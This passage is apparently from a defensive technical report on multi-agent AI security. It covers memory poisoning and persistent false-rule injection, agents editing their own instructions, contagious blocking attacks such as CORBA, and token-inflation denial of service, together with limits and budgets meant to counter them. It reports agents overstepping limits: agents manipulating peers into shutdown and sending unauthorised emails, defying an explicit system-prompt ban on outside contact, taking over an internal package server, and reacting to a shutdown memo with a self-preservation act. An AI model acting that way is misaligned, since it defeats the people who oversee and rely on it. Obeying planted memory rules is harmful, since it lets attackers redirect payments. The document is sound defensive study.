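Comparing an agent with a fresh one helps explain prompt drift, and it also works across runs if the company saved a copy of the starting state on the first day. If runs from that copy and runs from the current state differ on the same inputs, the likely cause is state carried over from earlier runs. If the saved copy no longer behaves as it did at first, the model or the environment has probably changed.

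Repetition does make a rare event more likely to happen at least once. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of saving a harmful change, such as a false supplier note. The chance of at least one in 100 runs is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

or 63.4%. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the 1% never changes. The hundredth run is no more likely than the first to save a harmful change. If harmful changes came in clusters, for example because many invoices came from one compromised supplier, the chance of at least one would be lower for the same average rate.

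A short test cannot rule out a low rate of harmful changes. If 100 test runs produce no harmful change, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

### One false rule, from message to payment

Suppose a thief breaks into a supplier's email account and adds a note to a genuine invoice. According to the note, the buyer has agreed to skip its usual phone check if this supplier changes banks. The account number on the invoice is correct, so the first payment reaches the supplier.

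| Run | What happens | What the next run can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice reader repeats the remark in its report, and the coordinator passes it to the supplier checker | Nothing yet |
| 1 | The supplier checker saves a note that this supplier's bank changes need no phone check | The false note |
| 12 | The checker reads the note and writes a new summary of the supplier, which includes the rule | The false note and the summary |
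| 40 | The thief sends an invoice with a different account number, and the invoice reader copies it accurately | The false note and the summary |
| 40 | The checker finds the rule and approves the new account, and the payer pays the thief | The false note, the summary and a ledger entry for the payment |

By run 40, the first invoice is no longer in any agent's context. Someone reading only that run's messages would see the team applying what looks like company policy. Wang, Ba and colleagues call this kind of attack persistent memory rule injection in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026).

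The third agent's note in run 1 is the crucial step because it turns a supplier's claim into the team's own rule without recording its source. After run 12, deleting that note would no longer be enough to remove the rule. Yang and colleagues say that an original entry *persists* when it stays in memory, and that a false rule *propagates* when agents write it into new or previously harmless entries.

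### How often poisoned memories work

Yang and colleagues tested 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. They planted malicious text in a single tool result, then let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. In an example similar to the purchasing team's, an email misrepresents a user's preferences and the agent forwards every later invoice to an attacker.

They measured the later effect in two ways:

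behavioural reach = runs with at least one later success / all runs

task-level reach = later sessions with a success / all later sessions

An attack succeeds in a session if the agent does what the attacker wanted. Suppose four runs each have ten sessions after the attack. If the attack succeeds in one session of the first run, five of the second and none of the others, behavioural reach is 2/4, or 50%, and task-level reach is 6/40, or 15%. High behavioural reach with low task-level reach means that the attack succeeds at least once in many runs, but in few sessions overall.

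All five memory systems were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Some extract separate facts from a session, while others keep linked notes or a graph of people and events. The main tests used GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model. When a second model repeatedly revised the planted text to suit each memory system, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%. A company that changes its memory software should therefore repeat its security tests, even if it keeps the same model.

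An agent can store a false rule without ever acting on it, so *MemHarmBench* (2026) treats storage and later use as separate steps. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports average success rates of about 98% for storing malicious content and about 60% for activating it later. A test that checks only for bad actions would miss many of the stored rules.

A refusal may not remove the danger either. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that a model may refuse a malicious instruction but leave it in a memory file. A later session could still act on it, especially if the company has since switched to a weaker model.

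A stored rule can also persist after the agent moves on to other work. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a user asked an agent a harmless question about a text, an image or a PDF that contained a hidden rule. Later, when the user asked for a new calendar event, the agent added the attacker's account as an attendee. The attack often still worked with five harmless interactions in between.

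Commercial assistants have the same weakness. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes attacks that made ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about their users. Defences that rely on extra instructions gave inconsistent results. Detectors that use a model's internal activity separated attacks from harmless text much better, with scores of 0.93 to 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores fell to between 0.74 and 0.85 when the researchers transferred a detector from one model to another.

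Some attacks depend on unrealistic conditions. *Zombie Agents* (2026) studies agents that keep a planted instruction in long-term memory while doing normal work for their users. *When Agents Remember Too Much* objects that this attack requires the memory to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. Storing only selected content may not protect an agent, however, because *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive that selection.

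Shared files can carry malicious content from one agent's memory to another's. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 30 people with personal assistants that exchanged files, and planted malicious content in three of the files. In each of 12 runs, the content spread until it had reached every assistant or could reach no more, which took 51 to 55 time steps. Only 77 to 148 of the 870 possible writer-reader pairs shared a file, so the spread did not need a dense network. The researchers ran each model only once in each simulated world and treat these results as descriptive.

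Memory can also go wrong without an attacker. *Zombie Agents* cites work by Shao and colleagues (2025) on harmful drift that arises when agents update themselves from their own experience. In the purchasing team, the supplier checker might notice that its last 50 phone checks found no problem and save a note that such checks are unnecessary.

### Agents that edit their own instructions

A supplier note influences an agent only when the software retrieves it. Some agents can also change text that they read at every step. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six such agents in February 2026, when 20 researchers talked to them over two weeks and tried to make them fail. Four agents ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6.

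The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework. Each had its own virtual machine and could use email, the chat service Discord and the machine's command line. OpenClaw stores an agent's persona, operating instructions, tool conventions and user profile in text files and loads them into the context on every turn. It also keeps a long-term memory file and daily logs. Before compaction, it prompts the agent to save important information. The agent can edit all these files, including its operating instructions, so its changes to part of its own system prompt carry over to later runs.

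The agents used this ability often. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) counts 707 edits that three of the agents made to text files over 22 days and 335 sessions, including 71 to the long-term memory file. Many were ordinary logs and essays, so the count does not measure how often an agent changed its own rules.

Some changes in behaviour had nothing to do with these files. Scheduled tasks often failed early in the study, until an upgrade of OpenClaw on 10 February fixed the errors. Someone who compared the agents' behaviour before and after that date without knowing about the upgrade could have wrongly concluded that the agents had learned to be more reliable.

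In the study's tenth case, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for managing a Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on an outside website where the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added a list of banned members and "holidays" on which agents were to behave in particular ways.

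When the researcher reminded Ash to read the document and act on it, Ash refused about half the time. The researcher then reworded the instructions, sometimes using what Ash had written in its refusals, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, sent unauthorised emails and removed people from the server. It also gave other agents the link without being asked.

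Making the memory file read-only after Ash saved the link would not have prevented this, because the harmful edits were in the linked document. The memory file's version history would also have shown no change. The company running the purchasing team could avoid the problem by storing an approved copy of any outside rules document and having software load only that copy. A person would then have to approve each new version.

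One researcher tried this on one agent, so a general failure rate can't be inferred from the case. The agents also had more freedom than OpenClaw's defaults allow, and Shapira and colleagues ignored OpenClaw's advice to keep untrusted people away from an agent's communication channels.

How a request arrives may affect whether an agent complies. Another agent running Kimi K2.5 repeatedly refused when a researcher openly asked it to change a bank account number in stored emails. Ash had helped write its constitution, so later additions may have looked like part of its own rules.

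### Eight virtual worlds over 16 days

In September 2026, Emergence AI published its second study, Emergence World 2, which followed larger groups for longer. Inc. Russia reports that it had eight worlds with ten agents each. Seven worlds each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed several. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports only seven worlds, perhaps because it leaves out the mixed one. Most worlds ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, but the Grok world ended on the fourth day when its agents ran out of simulated energy.

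The researchers sent malicious messages in three waves from the fourth to the seventh day. Agents in all seven worlds that faced the attack recognised the danger and warned others. Some still went on using the content, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open a malicious address again. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that a check immediately after the attack could have led the researchers to think the problem was over.

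The delayed visit happened once, and the researchers ran each world only once, so it is weak evidence of how often stored addresses cause problems. It is still a concrete reason to inspect agents' memories after an attack, even if the agents recognised the attack.

A false message also led agents to rewrite their shared rules. On the tenth day, every agent saw a forged memo about a law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including their world. Inc. Russia reports that agents in every world acted before checking the memo. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini group passed an act to preserve its legacy. Over the next five days, it adopted several constitutional amendments, including one that abolished its central bank. DeepSeek agents published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating.

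Changing the system prompt did not always undo a shared goal. Agents in the Claude world decided to contact people outside the simulation, and they continued through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their system prompt. After the researchers closed off contact, the agents sent each other about 81% fewer messages, although they had been told to keep working. This result is consistent with memories being able to compete with new instructions, but with only one run, the effect of memory can't be separated from that of the model or the agents' continuing conversation.

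### How harmful state builds up

The 63.4% calculation covers only whether a harmful change ever appears. A company also needs to know how many later runs the change affects, which depends on how quickly someone repairs it.

Suppose a clean run has a 1% chance of leaving harmful state behind, and an affected run has a 5% chance of ending with a repair. If *q*ₜ is the probability that run *t* starts with harmful state, then

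*q*ₜ₊₁ = 0.95*q*ₜ + 0.01(1 − *q*ₜ)

The first term covers harmful state that nobody repairs, and the second covers new harmful state. In the long term, *q* stops changing and settles at

*q* = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 0.167

On average, the group then has 100 clean runs followed by 20 affected ones before a repair, so about 16.7% of runs (20/120) are affected. A group that starts clean approaches this level gradually. The chance that the next run is affected is 7.7% after 10 runs and 15.9% after 50.

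Either halving the rate of new harm or doubling the rate of repair would lower the long-term figure to 9.1%. Without repairs, it would eventually approach 100%.

The calculation assumes that both probabilities stay constant, that state is either clean or harmful, and that a repair removes all of the harm. Propagation would make the last two assumptions false. In the purchasing team, the false rule becomes harder to remove once the checker has copied it into a summary. An affected run also may not cause a loss, because a false note about one supplier has no effect until that supplier, or someone posing as it, sends an invoice.

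### What to keep and what to erase

Each way of limiting carried state also gives up some useful learning:

| Control | Effect on the false supplier rule | What it leaves open | Learning it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only instructions | The checker cannot add the rule to its system prompt | The checker can still save it as a supplier note | Improvements that agents make to their own procedures |
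| Recorded sources | Software can see that the rule came from an invoice and refuse to treat it as policy | False statements from trusted sources | Useful notes with no recorded source |
| Version history | Someone can trace the rule to run 1 and restore the earlier notes | Payments made before anyone notices | Good notes saved since then, unless someone adds them back |
| Full reset after each run | The note disappears before run 2 | Harm within a run, and false data outside the memory | Everything the agents learned |

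Read-only instructions prevent good edits as well as bad ones. In *Bad Memory*, some agents responded to an attack by deleting the malicious text or adding security rules to their own files, while others moved risky instructions to a more trusted place. A company could keep much of the benefit of good edits by letting agents propose changes for a person to approve, though this would slow down harmless improvements, such as a better way of reading one supplier's invoices.

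Recording the source of each memory lets agents keep learning, provided that software does the recording instead of the agents. If the supplier checker wrote its own labels, it could mark the thief's remark as company policy. The label also has to follow the text into later summaries, or no one could use it to trace the rule back to the invoice in run 12. *TRACE* (2026) presents a system that checks whether a memory is still valid before an agent in a group reuses it. Its developers warn that it can block useful memories when records of their origin are incomplete, and recommend showing the reason for each rejection and letting authorised users recover the memory.

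Version history does not stop a false note, but it makes repair faster and more complete. If the software also logs which version each run read, the company could find the false note and every payment that depended on it. Restoring an old version is a crude repair when the store has many authors, because it also removes correct notes on other suppliers.

Full resets are the strongest protection against bad memories, but only if the starting copy is clean. *When Agents Remember Too Much* restored a clean copy before each test. If a company made its copy after run 1, every reset would bring back the false rule.

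Resets also discard the main benefit of memory, which is that agents can learn from past sessions. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes Agent Workflow Memory, which turns past sessions into reusable procedures, and ReasoningBank, which draws general strategies from both successes and failures. Agents also need some records just to avoid repeating work. An email agent in *Agents of Chaos* kept answering messages it had already answered until the researchers restricted it to unread ones. If the purchasing team erased its ledger along with its supplier notes, it might pay the same invoice twice.

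Resetting less often is a compromise. In the calculation above, restoring a clean copy every 20 runs, with the same rate of repairs in between, would lower the average share of affected runs from 16.7% to 6.8%. Each reset would still erase up to 20 runs of learning, unless someone reviewed the new notes and added the good ones to the clean copy.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. The purchasing team could restrict some kinds of memory more than others. It could start each run with fresh contexts and read-only rules, keep the ledger permanently, and allow supplier notes only on matters such as delivery times and invoice layouts. A note could then help the invoice reader find a due date but could not cancel a phone check.

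## How loops and repeated runs cause denial of service

A group of agents can become unusable even when its instructions, memory and data are all correct. Denial of service means making a system unavailable, or too slow or costly to use. Attackers can cause it deliberately, but agents also cause it themselves by continuing work that nobody told them how to end. It takes four forms:

| Failure | Example in the purchasing team | Where it shows |
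|---|---|---|
| Agents stop doing useful work | The ledger keeper gives the same meaningless reply to every task message | Unfinished cases |
| Messages go round in a loop | The coordinator and the supplier checker keep asking each other for one more comment | A rising message count for one case |
| Each task costs far more | A lookup tool makes the supplier checker call it repeatedly before it returns the right answer | The bill, since the results look normal |
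| Agents overload a shared service | All five agents query the ledger so often that it stops responding | Errors and delays for everyone who uses the service |

These failures often occur together. Two agents in a loop do no useful work, and their messages raise the cost of the case and may slow down a server that others need. The failures still need different remedies. A spending limit, for example, ends a loop but doesn't get a blocked ledger keeper working again.

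### Agents that block one another

An agent can stop being useful without crashing if it spends every turn on the same pointless reply. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, designed an attack that spreads this condition through a group. The name stands for Contagious Recursive Blocking Attack, and the malicious text has two properties:

- Self-repetition: the agent's reply restates the malicious text, so the agent produces the same reply again when it reads its own output at the next turn.
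- Transmission: the agent also sends the reply to its neighbours, which block themselves and pass it on.

The researchers count an agent as blocked from time *t*ₘ if

*a*ₜ(*P*) = *R* for every *t* ≥ *t*ₘ

Here *P* is the malicious text, *R* is the blocking reply and *a*ₜ(*P*) is what the agent writes at time *t* after reading *P*. Because *R* restates *P*, the attack should in theory reach every agent connected to the first one, directly or through other agents. An interceptor can also make a group give up on its task, but it has to keep rewriting one victim's messages, whereas CORBA needs only one injection.

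The experiments used AutoGen and Camel with four models released by early 2025. The researchers planted the text in a randomly chosen agent and measured the share of agents blocked, averaged over ten trials. Their baseline was an earlier prompt injection that makes an agent repeat an action a fixed number of times and ask others to do the same.

In groups where everyone could read every message, CORBA blocked 79% of ten GPT-4o-mini agents in AutoGen, compared with 52% for the baseline. But the baseline blocked more agents in 8 of the 24 combinations of model, framework and group size, including all six with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents in AutoGen, CORBA blocked 22% and the baseline 74%.

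CORBA had a clearer advantage when messages had to travel from agent to agent. These are the percentages of agents blocked for two of the models:

| Topology | GPT-4o-mini, CORBA | GPT-4o-mini, baseline | GPT-4, CORBA | GPT-4, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 88.3 | 43.3 | 78.3 | 45.0 |
| Circle | 98.3 | 51.7 | 85.0 | 53.3 |
| Tree | 85.0 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 36.7 |
| Star | 96.7 | 73.3 | 91.7 | 71.7 |
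| Random | 73.3 | 35.0 | 75.0 | 56.7 |

The star was the most vulnerable topology for three of the four models. It also reached its peak fastest, after about four turns versus about six for the chain. This is a concern for the purchasing team, whose coordinator can pass a message to everyone.

A GPT-4o monitor that read the agents' messages caught fewer than a quarter of the attacks, but it was instructed to look for violence, pornography and other safety hazards, none of which appear in CORBA's text. Ordinary code that compares each reply with the previous ones might do much better, since a blocked agent by definition keeps giving the same reply. Zhou and colleagues did not test this or a limit on turns, and they measured blocked agents rather than lost work. Newer models may also resist more often, and a short warning like the one Papadopoulos and colleagues tested might help.

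### Conversations and scripts with no end

Loops can also start from ordinary requests. Shapira and colleagues tried four times to trap their OpenClaw agents in one. In the longest attempt, a researcher who owned neither Ash nor Flux asked the two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents continued for about an hour, then ended the exchange by cancelling the scheduled jobs that kept it going. By then they had designed an unrequested protocol for coordinating with each other. A monitor looking for repeated text would probably have missed this loop, because the agents kept writing something new.

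In another attempt, the researcher asked Ash to keep writing the time to a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, but it left the two scripts running. A limit on the agent's turns would not stop such scripts, because they run without the model.

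The remaining attempts ended within minutes. In one, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare the two.

Agents can appear to be stuck in a loop when a user is prompting them. In an earlier incident, the owner shut Flux down because it and another agent seemed unable to stop replying to each other, but a user had been prompting them every few messages.

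Missing end conditions also turn up in published software. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches source code for loops that let agents keep calling models or tools without an effective limit. They ran it on 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such loops in 47 of them. Fourteen were conversations between agents with no turn limit, 17 were unlimited retries and 16 were unlimited tool calls. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, the code called the model again whenever it returned an empty answer, and added another message to the conversation each time.

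The affected projects are only 0.7% of the total, but the program missed at least seven other loops. It also reads code without running it, so the study shows where endless loops could occur but doesn't measure how often they do.

### What a long conversation costs

A loop gets more expensive as it continues, because the software resends the earlier conversation with every model call. Suppose *n* agents share a group chat. In each round, every agent posts *m* tokens and rereads everything from the earlier rounds. In round *r*, one agent reads *nm*(*r* − 1) tokens, so the whole group reads *n*²*m*(*r* − 1). Over *R* rounds, the total is

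Σ *n*²*m*(*r* − 1) for *r* = 1 to *R* = *n*²*mR*(*R* − 1)/2

With 200 tokens per post, this gives:

| Agents | Rounds | Tokens written | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20,000 | 950,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 40,000 | 3,900,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 40,000 | 3,800,000 |

Doubling either the rounds or the agents doubles the amount written but roughly quadruples the amount read. At $2 per million input tokens, reading 40 rounds between five agents would cost $7.80. That is tolerable for one disputed invoice but not for a thousand. The formula leaves out system prompts and tool results, which add to the cost, and discounts for text the provider has recently processed, which reduce it.

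Agents use far fewer tokens when they reread less of the history. If each agent saw only the previous five rounds, 40 rounds would take 925,000 input tokens, which is less than 20 rounds take with the full history. The risk is that agents no longer see an instruction from an early round.

If each repeated run starts from the same state and does the same work, total token use grows only in proportion to the number of runs. But if each run adds *a* tokens to a memory file that every later run reads in full, then *K* runs read *aK*(*K* − 1)/2 tokens from that file. With 500 tokens added per run, the first 100 runs would read about 2.5 million tokens from it and the first 200 about 10 million.

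### Correct answers at many times the cost

A task can also consume excessive resources while appearing to go well. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) studies an attacker who controls an outside tool that an agent already uses. The attacker does not tamper with the agent, its model or the user's request. The tool returns the correct result only after the agent has made several calls, each padded with long filler text.

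The researchers tested six models on two sets of simple tasks. These are three of the results:

| Model and task set | Output tokens, normal | Output tokens, attacked | Multiple | Tasks completed, normal | Completed at inflated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, BFCL | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ToolBench | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Seed-32B, ToolBench | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90.4% | 84.3% |

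Mistral's multiple of 658 is the highest in the study, in large part because its normal answers are short. Seed wrote more tokens under attack, but its multiple was only 66. The absolute figure of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per request is more useful to a company than the multiple.

The attack also hurt other users of the same machines. It raised the use of working memory on the graphics processors from under 1% to between 35% and 74%, and slowed an unrelated job running at the same time to about half its normal speed. Monitors that looked for unsafe behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The tests ran in a simulator with one tool per task, so the effect on agents that combine many tools could differ.

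A malicious tool can instead inflate what the agent reads. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that return bulky but plausible results, which the agent's software then includes in every later model call. Total input reached up to 14,293 times the size of the first call. The most expensive of 69 attacked sessions cost $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive of nine harmless ones. The researchers limited the length and budget of every session, so an agent without such limits could spend more.

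Deleting old tool results is a poor solution. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents using two providers each succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases after deletion. When ordinary code replaced the old results with short lists of facts, they succeeded in 10 and 11 of the 12 cases. On other tasks, keeping the raw results cost 21% to 36% more than either deleting them or replacing them with lists of facts.

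### Overloading a shared service

Shapira and colleagues also tested how easily an outsider could exhaust an owner's resources. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her. Each created a memory file that grew with every exchange, and neither told its owner. She then sent emails with attachments of about 10 MB each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth.

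Ten such attachments total only 100 MB, and each agent had 20 GB of disk space, so a full disk was probably not the cause. The same emails might have disabled the server even if no agent had been reading them. The growing memory files are a problem specific to agents, because the researcher created a lasting burden with a single polite request.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes a larger outage at the company in the weeks before the attack. Beginning on June 26, 2026, agents in a hacking evaluation gained administrator rights on OpenAI's internal package server and used it heavily. Late on July 4, their sustained activity made the server unavailable.

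A week earlier, on June 27, a security tool had reported that something was probing the research network. Responders traced the probing to the evaluation and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Responders found the administrator-level compromise only after the outage triggered another alert on July 5. They took the server offline that day. The evaluations resumed on July 7, the day before agents started the message board that led to the Hugging Face attack.

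An ordinary traffic limit might have prevented the outage, but OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the server. When agents share a login, a server can't easily limit each one separately or tell which one is using too much. OpenAI removed the shared login from new research workloads after the outage.

### Limits on turns, hops and repetition

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several independent stop conditions. An agent should stop when a check confirms that it has reached its goal, when it has taken a fixed number of steps (typically 20 to 50), when its budget runs out, when it makes no progress, or when it encounters an error it can't fix.

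Most popular frameworks offer a step limit, but Hou and colleagues point out that the limit has to cover the whole loop. If the payer may take 20 turns and the coordinator restarts it after every failure, each restart allows 20 more. Retry limits multiply in the same way. If the coordinator, the payer and the payment tool each try up to three times, one failed payment can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the bank.

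A fixed limit can also interrupt legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit of five tool-using turns in a row, and it interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. When they changed it to apply only if the conversation was growing unusually fast, it interrupted none. The revised set of defences still stopped all 41 recorded attacks, but a check on the size or growth of the context acted first every time, so the test doesn't show that the revised turn limit can stop an attack by itself.

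Computer networks use hop limits to keep messages from circulating forever. The software attaches a counter to each message, lowers it whenever someone forwards the message, and discards the message at zero. None of the studies above tests hop limits on agents, but the limits have predictable weaknesses. If five agents can all message one another and each forwards everything to the other four, a limit of three hops still allows 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 messages. In a chain of five, the same limit would stop an honest message from the first agent before it reached the last. The counter must also carry over to replies, or an attack like CORBA would start a new count every time an agent restated the text.

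For duplicate detection, the *Guide* suggests stopping an agent when its last three outputs or file states are identical. This should catch the simplest form of CORBA, but an attacker can evade it by varying the wording or size of each message. It can also stop an agent that is only waiting. A payer waiting for the bank's confirmation may send the same query ten times and get the same answer, and stopping it would leave the payment unconfirmed.

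Checking for progress avoids some of these problems, as long as the evidence doesn't come from the suspected agent or tool. The tool in *Beyond Max Tokens* sent the agent progress notices throughout the attack. Software could instead check whether the case file had gained a required entry. Such a check would have ended the conversation between Ash and Flux only if someone had first defined what the conversation was meant to produce.

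### Spending limits

A spending limit works regardless of what causes the spending, but a fixed limit has to be high enough for the hardest legitimate task. Zhang and colleagues compared two limits on 24 workflows with Mistral Small 4, a 2026 model. The agent completed 13 workflows with a fixed limit of 10 cents, and 22 with a limit that rose to 13 and then 16 cents as software verified that the agent had reached set milestones. The average cost rose from 9.9 to 11.3 cents.

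The researchers did not test a fixed limit of 16 cents, which might have done equally well on these honest tasks. But with the milestones, an attacker who stalls the agent never unlocks the extra money.

Limits are harder to enforce when agents work in parallel. Suppose five agents share $1, and each checks the balance before spending 50 cents. If they all check at once, they all see $1, and together they spend $2.50. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this kind of overspending in all 30 runs. It occurred in none of 30 runs when the software locked the budget so that only one agent at a time could check it and set money aside.

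Khan also collected 63 real cases of agents exceeding their budgets from public reports about 21 software projects. The largest loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for complaints about cost, so the collection shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

Reserving money for each call requires estimating its cost, and Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual amount. The software returns the unused part afterwards, but until then it may refuse other agents even though most of the money is unspent.

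### How a limit can block honest work

A strict limit gives an attacker a new way to deny service by using up the allowance. Suppose the purchasing team shares a million tokens a day. A compromised supplier checker, or an honest one using a malicious tool, could use them all by mid-morning. The limit would cap the company's bill, but the payer couldn't pay anyone until the next day.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with single agents running two 2026 models. Its software gives each part of a task a token budget based on honest runs, and retries don't renew it. The software also stops an agent that repeats identical calls or makes no verified progress. A separate reserve of 10% of the total budget covers up to three attempts to resume interrupted work.

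The defence worked best against oversized tool results. In the heaviest such attack on Qwen3.8-Flash, it reduced token use from about 913,000 to about 211,000. It saved only about 5% against false error messages that encouraged retries. In the heaviest attack that repeatedly added large blocks of text to the context, the protected agent used fewer tokens than an unprotected one, but its success rate was lower, at 43% compared with 57%.

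The reserve prevented much worse losses:

| Attack on Qwen3.8-Flash | Tasks completed with the reserve | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text added repeatedly to the context | 58% | 21% |
| Oversized tool results | 64% | 23% |
| False errors | 55% | 31% |

With no attack, the agent completed 76%. Strict budgets without a reserve would therefore have let an attacker stop most of the work by triggering them.

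*OTora* (2026), a study of attacks that slow agents down, concludes that fixed limits can't solve this problem, because some legitimate tasks need as much computation as an attack. A limit high enough for those tasks to finish also leaves room for an attack. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attack often adapted to caps on tokens and tool calls by using as much as the caps allowed.

Separate quotas keep one agent from using up everyone's share. If each member of the purchasing team had 200,000 tokens a day, a compromised supplier checker could exhaust only its own. But at the end of the month, the invoice reader might need 350,000 tokens in a day while the others used 50,000 each. It would have to stop at 200,000 even though the others had left 600,000 unused. *Big Bird* (2025) describes a similar problem with the privacy budgets that browsers use to limit what advertisers can measure. Websites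 can drain a shared budget, but tight caps for each site hurt small advertisers, which may use their share in bursts.

Quotas also depend on knowing which agent caused the token use. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that tying quotas to verified identities improves accountability but makes them harder to manage. Even then, the agent that uses the tokens may not be the one responsible. A compromised supplier checker could write a 50,000-token note in the case file, and the payer would use up its quota by reading the note four times. The company could limit the length of each entry, or count the tokens used to read it against the quota of the agent that wrote it.

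The payer should also have its own quota that no other agent can use. If that quota still runs out, the software could send invoices due that day to a person, so that running out would only delay the payments.
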